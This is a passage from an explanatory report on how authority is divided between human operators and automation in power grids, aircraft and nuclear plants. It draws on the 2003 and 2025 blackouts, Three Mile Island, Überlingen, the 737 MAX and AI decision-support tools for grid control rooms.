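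Most of the control system kept collecting accurate data. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the grid screen by screen, although at times a screen took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. But FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn them that the alarm system had failed. Some paper charts showed flat lines because their data had stopped changing, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

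| Time | On the grid | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | Nothing, until a neighbouring company calls at 14:32 |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and stays disconnected | Nothing |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and stays disconnected | Voltages are falling and power stations are reporting disturbances |
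| 15:41 | Star–South Canton disconnects for good | The computers are not updating (15:42) and this line is out (15:45) |
| 15:39 to 16:05 | Smaller lines overload and fail one after another | The grid is in serious trouble, but they declare no emergency |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the blackout spreads | |

The first line to stay out was carrying only 44 per cent of its permitted load, and the next two were also within their emergency limits. All three failed because trees had grown too close to them. An overload alarm would therefore not have warned the operators of the first failure. They needed the much simpler alarm that reports an open breaker.

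### Why telephone calls did not correct the picture

The neighbouring company, American Electric Power (AEP), had seen the 14:27 disconnection because it controlled the other end of the line. Its staff called at 14:32, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. They called again at 15:19, after equipment on site had confirmed the disconnection. The operator replied that there had been no alarms and therefore no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its evidence as a "fluke".

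Dixon, Wickens and McCarley measured this same reliance on an alarm's silence in students. In Ohio, operators trusted the lack of alarms over a correct report from another company, AEP, and AEP's staff then doubted the report because no alarm had sounded.

The calls became more frequent from 15:35. Staff at another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened, and staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about disturbances on its generator. An operator thought it might be "somebody else's problem". A tree-trimming crew saw the second line hit a tree but reported the wrong line, which the operator could see was still carrying power.

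Together, the calls contained much of the information needed to diagnose the problem, but FirstEnergy's operators rarely told one another about them. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines. They kept separate handwritten logs, and the control room had no wall map of the grid. The operators had also never used a simulator to train for a major disturbance.

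MISO was supposed to provide a second view, but its software was not working properly either. The network model had the wrong status for one line, which stopped the software from calculating the state of the grid. An analyst corrected the status around 13:00, but forgot to switch the automatic calculation back on and went to lunch. By the time colleagues noticed at about 14:40, another line had failed and the model did not reflect this. A MISO operator mistakenly said this line was in service, and an engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to make the calculation work on that assumption.

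MISO received the signals from FirstEnergy's breakers, but its screens showed them as changes in breaker status, and the operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. They discovered that evening, after the blackout, that the first line had gone out of service at 15:05. Accurate data had reached two control rooms, but nobody in either had interpreted it in time.

### Who could have cut off customers?

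By 16:05, the remedy that could still have worked was load shedding, or cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted the blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load at the time and less than 3 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout eventually affected. A cut of 500 to 1,000 megawatts might have been enough to save Sammis–Star if operators had made it before the third line failed at 15:41.

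Operators at FirstEnergy and MISO had the authority and the duty to shed load under the rules of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body for grid reliability. But the Task Force also found that MISO lacked "clear visibility, responsibility, authority, and ability" to do what was needed. Both findings can be true if MISO had formal authority but no clear procedure or means for using it.

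FirstEnergy's authority also had practical limits. The company could switch off few customers by remote control and had no equipment to shed load automatically. Its plan for cutting load was meant for energy shortages, in which crews go out to disconnect groups of customers in rotation. At 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, and Sammis–Star failed 21 minutes later. Even if the operators had ordered a cut of 1,500 megawatts at once, crews might not have completed it in that time.

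The operators therefore lacked information at 15:05 and increasingly lacked time after 15:45. NERC's rules gave a company 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after losing a line. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, so even operators who knew about the first failure could have lost the second line if they had taken the full 30 minutes.

NERC's rules were not legally enforceable in 2003, and it had no standard for keeping trees away from power lines. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations. The US Congress provided for mandatory rules in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first enforceable standards took effect in 2007.

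### How steadying the Spanish grid raised its voltage

The 2025 blackout began with voltage that was too high. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains this through reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors without doing useful work. Nearby voltage falls when equipment absorbs reactive power and rises when equipment supplies it. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so each region needs its own voltage-control equipment.

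A power line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. The amount it supplies depends on the square of its voltage, which hardly changes, and the amount it absorbs depends on the square of its current. Suppose a line supplies 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 60 at full current. At half the current it absorbs a quarter as much, 15 megavars, so it adds a net 45 megavars to the grid and raises the voltage. Reducing the load on a line, which was the aim in the example of the overloaded line, can therefore create a voltage problem.

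About half an hour before the blackout, power and voltage in Spain began to oscillate. The first episode started at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. The second started at 12:19 and lasted about three, with generators in Spain and Portugal swinging against those in eastern Europe. The operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, took four kinds of action to counter the oscillations.

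| Action | Purpose | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting ten power lines | A stronger network | Up, because each line carried less and absorbed less |
| Reducing exports to France | Less power over a weak connection | Up, for the same reason |
| Disconnecting some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power | Higher voltage, which improves damping | Up |
| Fixing the flow on a direct-current link to France | More stable operation | No direct effect |

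The fixed flow had a different drawback: Spain went on exporting power over that link after its own plants began to fail.

According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, the measures followed a protocol that the French and Spanish grid companies had agreed on. They damped the oscillations, and the voltage stayed within its permitted range. On this account, the operators made no obvious mistake, but solving the problem that the protocol was written for used up part of the margin they needed for the next one.

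The first oscillation was also a type that is hard to recognise. Later analysis traced it to the controls of a single renewable plant. Bialek notes that the usual measures, which work against groups of generators swinging against each other, may not work against oscillations caused by a plant's electronics.

### The last 80 seconds

Spain had few resources left to hold the voltage down. Wind and solar plants were producing about 70 per cent of its electricity, and under Spanish rules they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Only ten conventional power stations were providing dynamic voltage control, adjusting continuously as the voltage changed. Few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. Another station was due to join them but could not connect before the blackout.

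The panel gives the following times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnect in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

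These three losses add up to 2,010 megawatts. Smaller losses before and between them bring the total to more than 2,500 megawatts in the 78 seconds from 12:32:00 to 12:33:18, according to Power Peak Digest, which cites the panel's earlier factual report.

Each disconnection made the next more likely. When a plant shut down, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output carried less current and so absorbed less too. The voltage rose, and protective devices disconnected other plants to prevent damage. Rooftop solar systems also dropped out, which shifted the flows further in the same direction.

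The emergency plan could not stop the 2025 blackout. As the frequency fell, automatic equipment in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers, which is the normal defence when there is too little generation. But customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so this load shedding tends to raise the voltage. It could have saved the Ohio grid in 2003, but in Spain it countered the falling frequency while making the high voltage worse. An operator would have had to recognise this within seconds and override a defence that is right in most emergencies.

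Nobody could have stopped the 2025 blackout in the 22 seconds after the first large loss of generation. Only automatic protection, which Bainbridge recommended for failures this fast, could have acted in time.

### Would automatic switching have helped?

The panel counts manual switching of the shunt reactors among the causes. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's total shunt reactor capacity was connected. Connecting reactors had helped to steady the voltage until then, but the operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch each one manually. Power Magazine reports that they had disconnected some of those reactors only minutes earlier, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

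An automatic controller could have started reconnecting reactors as soon as the voltage crossed a set value. According to Enlit, the panel recommends activating reactors automatically, keeping larger reserves of reactive power and improving alarm settings. The case for automatic activation is strong because a reactor is easy to switch back off and the decision takes little judgement once the voltage is clearly too high.

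Automatic reactors alone might not have prevented the blackout. The unused 42 per cent was a national total, and reactors in the north could have done little for the south-west. Reactors also work in steps, so they cannot follow a rapidly changing voltage as smoothly as a generator can. An automatic controller needs some delay, or it would switch the reactors on and off with every voltage swing. Bialek (2026) gives such delays as one reason Spain's transformers, which adjust voltage automatically, responded slowly.

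An automatic controller could also have overridden the operators during the oscillations. The operators had disconnected reactors to raise the voltage and improve damping. A controller that responded only to voltage might have reconnected them while the operators still wanted them off. The designer would have to decide whether controlling voltage or damping oscillations takes priority, and the operators would need to know when the controller was about to act.

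heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* names a lack of automation among the factors. That is true of the reactors, but the cascade itself was almost entirely automatic. Protective devices disconnected one plant after another, each according to settings that somebody had chosen in advance and with no regard for the grid as a whole. The panel found that many of these settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. In effect, whoever chose the settings had decided when each plant would abandon the grid, and the operators had no veto.

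Most of the panel's recommendations therefore concern how automatic equipment behaves. It wants more generators to control voltage dynamically, better coordinated protection settings, better detection and damping of oscillations, and a defence plan that can cope with fast changes in voltage. It believes the necessary technology is available. Wind and solar plants already help control voltage in Portugal and Great Britain, because the electronics that connect them to the grid can absorb or supply reactive power.

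The Spanish operators lacked information as well as time. pv magazine reports that the panel found they had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators provided. About ten minutes passed between the end of the second oscillation and the first large loss of generation. A display of that gap would have been useless after 12:32:57, but during those ten minutes it could have shown the operators that their reserves were weaker than they appeared and given them a reason to connect more reactors early.

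### Who was responsible in Spain?

The panel concluded that the key problem was ineffective voltage control, and that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia, the resistance of heavy rotating machines to changes in frequency (quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*). Public debate had first focused on renewable energy as a possible cause, partly because wind and solar plants add little inertia. After the panel rejected that explanation, the debate turned to who was responsible for controlling the voltage.

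The Spanish government published its findings in June 2025. According to pv magazine, it blamed both poor planning by the grid company and generators that did not perform as required. Sara Aagesen, the minister in charge, said the generators that were supposed to control the voltage had not absorbed all the reactive power expected of them.

Red Eléctrica denied that it had planned badly. It said that power plants had disconnected improperly while the grid's voltage was still within legal limits (Industrial News, *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*). Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that its reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the dynamic voltage control that generators were required to provide. It wanted a service that would require all generators to provide this control and enforce that requirement.

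The case against Red Eléctrica starts with its role in planning. The company says it decides each day how many conventional plants the grid needs for voltage control, because renewable plants do not respond to the voltage. If ten plants were too few, or in the wrong places, that was Red Eléctrica's decision. It also had warnings before the blackout. A review by the American research institute EPRI, sponsored by the Spanish electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa, found that voltage in Spain had repeatedly exceeded its limits, often causing plants and customers to disconnect.

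The sponsors had an interest in that finding, and EPRI states that it gives no opinion on liability. The finding is also partly unfavorable to generators, because a company whose plant keeps disconnecting has reason to check its protection settings.

The panel supported part of Red Eléctrica's complaint, finding that some conventional generators had not met a requirement to match the reactive power asked of them at least 75 per cent of the time. But the panel also criticised the requirement, which did not specify how generators should respond to rapid changes and carried no financial penalty. If compliance were measured over an hour, for instance, a generator could miss its target for 15 minutes and still comply, even if it gave no help in the minute when the voltage got out of control.

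The grid company and the generators can both be right about the causes. If ten plants each deliver 70 per cent of what is required of them, together they provide only as much as seven plants delivering in full. The grid company could have scheduled more plants, and the generators could have delivered the full amount. Either might have left more margin, though it is uncertain whether either would have been enough.

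Spain's voltage rules left little room for error. The upper limit on its 400-kilovolt grid was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and the panel found that the Spanish limit was too close to the voltage at which plants disconnect. The Spanish regulator, CNMC, confirmed to the panel that the voltage could occasionally reach that limit. Red Eléctrica's statement that the voltage was legal therefore supports its complaint about early disconnections, but does not show that the grid was safe.

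pv magazine describes the panel's report as distributing responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the generators and the regulatory framework. That is a fair summary only of causal responsibility. The panel states that it does not assign liability or responsibility to anyone and leaves this to the national authorities. Its membership is another reason for caution. Its 49 members came from grid companies, regional coordination centres and regulators, including one from Red Eléctrica and three from CNMC, but none from a generating company. Two experts from unaffected grid companies, in Austria and Hungary, led it.

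Gaps in the evidence also made it harder to decide who was at fault. When the panel published its factual report in October 2025, it still lacked some of the data it had requested in Spain and had struggled to get good data from several distribution and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Without a plant's records, investigators may be unable to tell whether the plant disconnected at the voltage the rules allowed or too soon.

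Bialek reports that while the dispute continued, Spain's Red Eléctrica started authorising renewable plants to control voltage, and further rules on voltage control followed. This makes plants that used to follow a fixed ratio responsible for responding to the voltage automatically, before any operator has to step in.

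## Should the operator always have the last word?

The classic argument for giving the operator the last word comes from Charles Billings, an aviation safety researcher at NASA. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) proposed guidelines for automating cockpits around the pilot. He argued that because the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight, the pilot must be in command of everything on board, including the automation. To command it, the pilot has to stay involved, know what the automation is doing and be able to predict what it will do next. The operator therefore needs both the power to overrule the machine and enough information to know when to do so.

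American aviation rules also start from responsibility. They hold the pilot in command responsible for a flight however much the automation does, as the engineer Amy Pritchett points out in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*. There are practical reasons for the principle too. The operator may know something that no sensor measures, like the repair crew beside the town's line, and the computer can fail because of a broken part, a software error or wrong data.

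Inagaki calls the principle that the operator should have the last word reasonable, but doubts that it is always right. Levels 1 to 5 of the ten-level scale are consistent with it. Level 6, which gives the operator a limited time to veto the system's action, is the first that is not. Part of his case comes from William Rouse, who argued that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare to ask for it. Someone who has time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one.

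### When does it cost less to let the machine decide?

In a hypothetical example, a machine warns of a danger and either responds automatically or leaves the decision to the operator. Failing to act on a true warning does 100 units of harm, and acting on a false one does 20. The operator acts in time on 95 per cent of true warnings and acts on 20 per cent of false ones.

| Share of warnings that are true | Average cost if the machine always acts | Average cost if the operator decides |
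|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 × 20 = 2 | 0.90 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.10 × 0.20 × 20 = 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.50 × 20 = 10 | 0.50 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.50 × 0.20 × 20 = 4.5 |

Letting the machine act prevents the operator's misses, but it also means acting on false warnings that the operator would have rejected. With these figures, the machine is the better choice when more than about 76 per cent of warnings are true.

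Time pressure can reverse the result. Suppose the operator has less time and now acts on only half of the true warnings. If 50 per cent of warnings are true, leaving the decision to the operator costs 0.50 × 0.50 × 100 + 2 = 27, while the machine still costs 10. The machine would then be the better choice even though half its warnings are false, because the operator is too slow. The result also depends on the cost of a needless action. If that cost were 100 instead of 20, the operator would be the better choice even with 90 per cent of warnings true and the original response rates, at 6.5 against the machine's 10.

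The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It counts only the dangers that the machine detects, and an operator who is used to the machine acting alone may be less likely to notice the others. It assumes that the operator's response rates are fixed, although people respond less often to alarms that are frequently false. The operator in the model can only act or not act, but a real one might find another remedy. Using an average also treats one disaster as equal to many small losses, which a company or the public may not accept.

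### The last seconds before take-off

Inagaki analysed an engine failure during the take-off run. The crew should stop if the aircraft is below V1, the take-off decision speed, and otherwise continue. They have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and, if stopping, pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

In the model, the sensor sometimes gives a false alert, the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, and the loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert and found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide.

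| Speed of the aircraft | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| In between | The pilot or the computer, depending on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when the pilot may hesitate | The computer |

According to Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), an earlier analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman compared only the accuracy of people's and machines' decisions, while Inagaki also included the time within which a correction still works. Inagaki describes his result as proved, but the proof depends on the assumed costs and error rates, so it does not establish that any particular aircraft's computer is reliable enough to make the decision.

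Under the model, the pilot can also keep the decision at all speeds if the display changes. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots can misjudge which applies. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) found that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better. But decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer. A bare command is also hard to check, so a pilot who obeys it within a second has mostly nominal authority.

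Inagaki and two colleagues also simulated a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, where part of the emergency procedure is to shut off the flow through a pipe. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the task, and level 7 placed the least mental load on the operator. The operators were simulated too, so these results can suggest designs to test but can't show how a real crew would behave.

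Experiments gave mixed results. In one, participants managed resources better when they chose when to switch on the automation. In another, letting the computer choose seemed to work better when the workload changed suddenly. In a third, tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation, even when they were supposed to. The results support Rouse's concern about overloaded people, but they do not show that a computer should take over in general.

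### Warning, acting and blocking

A machine can step in because the operator has failed to do something or is about to do something wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) analyse both cases in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, using examples from driving. In the first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself.

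Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer recognises both the danger and the driver's failure to brake. A warning works only if the driver also responds in time. Suppose the computer recognises 95 per cent of dangers and 98 per cent of failures to brake, and the two kinds of error are independent. Automatic braking then works in 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 93 per cent of cases. If drivers respond in time to 80 per cent of warnings, a warning works in about 74 per cent.

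Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning mostly annoys the driver and weakens trust. The computer can reduce both errors by waiting for more information, but this leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning. Waiting therefore suits automatic action better than warnings.

In the second case, the driver is about to change lanes and has not noticed a faster car coming from behind. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer or ignore the driver's steering. Inagaki and Sheridan call stiffening the wheel "soft protection" because the driver can overcome it by steering harder. They call ignoring the driver's steering "hard protection". Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but if the computer is wrong, it blocks a safe manoeuvre and the driver cannot override it.

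In earlier simulator experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues had found that drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though the computer made no errors. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine doing what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They see soft protection as a possible compromise.

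### Three Mile Island: operators overrule a correct machine

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known case for blocking an operator's action. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out to show that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Water kept escaping, and after about two minutes emergency pumps automatically started to replace it.

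Within a few minutes the operators shut down one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the others. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. They concluded that the system held too much water. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the pressuriser, so its level rose even though the reactor was losing coolant. About half of the core eventually melted.

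President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island found that the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages. It also criticised the operators' training, unclear procedures, the control room and the industry's failure to learn from a similar event at another plant in 1977.

An automatic system that blocked the operators from reducing the flow would probably have prevented the damage, which counts against giving the operator the last word in every case. However, Billings's principle also requires the operator to be properly informed, and these operators were not. They also stopped the loss of water after more than two hours by closing a second valve, which the automatic system was not designed to do.

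Permanently preventing operators from stopping the emergency pumps would create another danger, because the pumps sometimes start by mistake and have to be stopped. Within weeks of the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants of the same design to keep the pumps running until specified conditions were met. One condition was that the water be at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. Operators could still stop the pumps, but no longer because of the pressuriser level alone.

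### Überlingen: which human has the last word?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two positions alone while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and part of his collision warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend only 43 seconds before the collision.

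Seven seconds later, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller, whose screen did not show TCAS advice, repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The German accident investigators named the controller's late and unsafe instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the TCAS advisory as immediate causes. They also found that the international rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated air traffic control as the main protection and TCAS as an addition to it, so the crew had some reason to follow the controller.

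The principle that a human must have the last word would not have settled this conflict, because the controller and both captains were human. It also does not account for the coordination between the two aircraft's TCAS units, which advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. This advice protects both aircraft only if neither crew does the opposite, so a captain who uses personal judgement can make the other aircraft's correct manoeuvre dangerous.

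After the accident, international rules made clear that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre and can refuse it in an emergency, but they no longer have to choose between the two instructions in a few seconds. Airbus later enabled the A380's autopilot to fly the manoeuvre, though pilots can disconnect it.

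### The 737 MAX: authority that came too late

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the strongest case against letting a machine act on its own assessment. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Both aircraft had MCAS, software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

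The pilots could counter MCAS with the electric trim switches, which move the tail, or stop it by cutting off the trim motor with two other switches. But MCAS started again five seconds after they released the trim switches. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped nose-down trim from other automatic functions on the 737, did not stop MCAS. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual, so the manual could not help the Lion Air crew identify the problem.

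According to the Indonesian investigation, the Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft soon dived into the sea. The evening before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, cut off the trim motor and completed their flight. Recovery was therefore possible, but it depended on the crew recognising the problem among several other warnings.

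The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They cut off the motor but were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off. American investigators, commenting on the Ethiopian report, agreed that MCAS had contributed but argued that the crew could have recovered by managing speed and trim correctly.

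Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and respond within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the outcome catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing for testing the unwanted movement without the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. The assumed response time was therefore based on an easier task than the crews faced.

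In the calculation above, the penalty for a needless action was 20, a fifth of the penalty for a missed warning. On the 737 MAX, a needless action repeated over several minutes could destroy the aircraft. Inagaki's argument does not support giving MCAS such authority, because his case for the machine depends on how reliable its information is and how much harm its errors do. A better-informed crew would have had a better chance, as Billings's principle implies, but the right to intervene could not make up for a dangerous design. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot move the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column.

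In 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its pilot used force against the autopilot. The pilot had accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then pushed on the controls to continue descending without properly cancelling the command. As Inagaki recounts, the autopilot treated the push as a disturbance and countered it, because it was still following the pilot's earlier instruction.

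### Limits that pilots can or cannot cross

Modern airliners differ in whether the pilot or the computers have the last word. Airbus aircraft since the A320 have flight-envelope protection with hard limits. In normal operation, the computers keep the aircraft from stalling, banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), however far the pilot moves the control stick. After certain failures, some of these limits disappear. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by using more force.

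Hard limits let a pilot react quickly without judging exactly how close the aircraft is to its limits. American investigators noted that during the 2009 landing on the Hudson, the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. They also found that the protection software kept the nose from rising quite as far as it otherwise could have.

The usual argument for soft limits is that a pilot may have to damage the aircraft to save it. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled out of a dive at about 5 g, twice the Airbus limit. The aircraft was damaged but landed safely. A hard limit on g could have prevented that recovery, though a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

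Hard limits also depend on correct measurements. In 2008, false data about the angle of the airflow made the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 push the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. The crew later landed safely. On the 737 MAX, the same kind of false data made the computers push the nose down repeatedly. Designers therefore have to limit how long a wrong intervention can last, as well as how likely it is.

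The two manufacturers' accident records would not settle which design is safer, because their aircraft also differ in age, displays and controls. Hard limits are easiest to justify where the sensors are reliable and crossing the limits almost never helps. Soft limits are better where the pilot may have a good reason to cross them and enough time to recognise it.

### The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance

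The strongest practical evidence for letting a machine take over comes from fighter aircraft. A pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness, and a disoriented pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground. DefenceTalk reports that the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, if the system predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last moment. The pilot doesn't have to act but can override the system. In one recorded case, a student pilot passed out during a training flight and regained consciousness while the system was pulling the aircraft up.

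The published number of saves has grown. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, by AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. More recently, JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reported a figure of at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots from Lockheed Martin's head in Israel. The US Navy is also going to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

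These figures come from organisations with an interest in the system, and they count saves but not needless pull-ups. The old crash figures aren't directly comparable, since they cover a different period and set of aircraft. Still, an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so at least some of the saves required a system that could act without the pilot's permission.

The timing of the manoeuvre avoids much of the usual conflict over authority. A conscious pilot who intends to fly low will normally pull up before the system has to, so if the aircraft reaches the last safe moment without a response, the pilot has probably not chosen that path. The waiting that Inagaki and Sheridan describe is therefore useful here, and it is possible because the machine can react almost instantly. The timing also fits their suggestion that people accept help with something they have failed to do.

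Avoiding other aircraft is harder, because they can manoeuvre too. AFRL successfully tested a combined system for avoiding ground and mid-air collisions in 2017, but later reported that the system still lacked a suitable data link for aircraft to share their position, speed and height. As at Überlingen, the aircraft have to coordinate before an automatic manoeuvre can protect them both.

### Nuclear plants that do not count on the operator

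Nuclear designers often avoid relying on quick human action. In their safety analysis they "credit" an operator's action only if they can expect the operator to carry it out in time. For many designs, they credit no operator action in the first minutes of a serious fault, commonly up to 30, so the automatic systems must keep the reactor safe by themselves. The AP1000, an American reactor design, is meant to keep its core cool for 72 hours after a design-basis accident without any operator action.

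This can leave the operators' authority intact. They can watch, diagnose the fault and prepare for later actions, and in many designs they can still intervene. They have time to think because they are not needed to prevent damage in the first minutes. If the Spanish grid had met a similar standard for high voltage in 2025, its defences would not have depended on operators switching reactors by hand.

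Designing a safety system on the assumption that operators will do nothing protects against operators who do too little or respond too late. It would not have been enough at Three Mile Island, where the operators interfered with a protection that was already working. The British nuclear regulator's design principles cover both problems. For faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, they call for safety systems that start automatically and need no human help. Staff should also be able to start a protective action but not cancel a correct one. Defining "correct" is difficult because the designer has to decide in advance which measurements will show that the protection is no longer needed, and a fault may make those measurements wrong.

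## How do control rooms now share work with AI tools?

Designers of nuclear plants settle most questions of authority before construction starts. Grid companies are adding AI tools to existing control rooms, so they have to settle these questions again for each tool. Leyli-abadi and colleagues define three modes in which operators and AI work together in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic.

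In AI-assisted full human control, the software collects and combines information and may suggest what to do, but the operator carries out every action. In joint human-AI decision-making, the operator and the software can each observe, decide and act independently, so they have to keep each other informed about who is doing what. In full AI-based control, the software performs whole functions by itself, while the operator decides how to combine them and must be able to take back detailed control if something fails.

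These modes are coarser than the ten levels of automation. A machine that waits for approval and one that acts unless the operator objects would probably both count as joint decision-making, although they divide authority very differently. Leyli-abadi and colleagues assign a mode only to GridOptions, a tool of the Dutch transmission system operator TenneT. The other two placements in the table follow from their definitions of the modes.

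| System | What the software does | What the operator does | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, at TenneT | Finds and compares switching plans | Chooses a plan and carries it out | AI-assisted human control |
| Optimizer, at the Swiss TSO Swissgrid | Chooses and activates balancing energy | Checks the results | Full AI-based control, for one task |
| Language-model assistant, a research prototype for the Greek grid | Chooses and runs analyses, some of them only after approval | Asks questions, gives approval and makes all decisions about the grid | AI-assisted human control |

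### GridOptions: a list of plans

GridOptions helps operators relieve overloaded lines by changing the connections inside substations. The lines in a substation meet at conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two and sends power along different routes, at almost no cost. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version, which covered nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Their connections can be arranged in far more ways than an operator could examine by hand.

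Operators use forecasts every evening to check whether the grid can cope with the next day, and the tool supports this check. It calculates the power flows for each permitted arrangement at each time of day, both with everything working and after the loss of any one element. It allows at most three open couplers and rejects arrangements in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid. It then selects from the remaining arrangements those that stay within the limits for long periods, and combines them into plans for the whole day.

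The best plan depends on how much extra switching a lower load is worth. Suppose a day has three periods, and the busiest line would carry 85, 98 and 86 per cent of its limit under the normal arrangement, or 87, 82 and 87 per cent under an alternative. A plan's score is the sum of its three loads plus a penalty *s* for each switch the operators have to make, and a lower score is better.

| Plan | Cost | Cheapest when |
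|---|---|---|
| Normal arrangement all day | 85 + 98 + 86 = 269 | *s* is above 13 |
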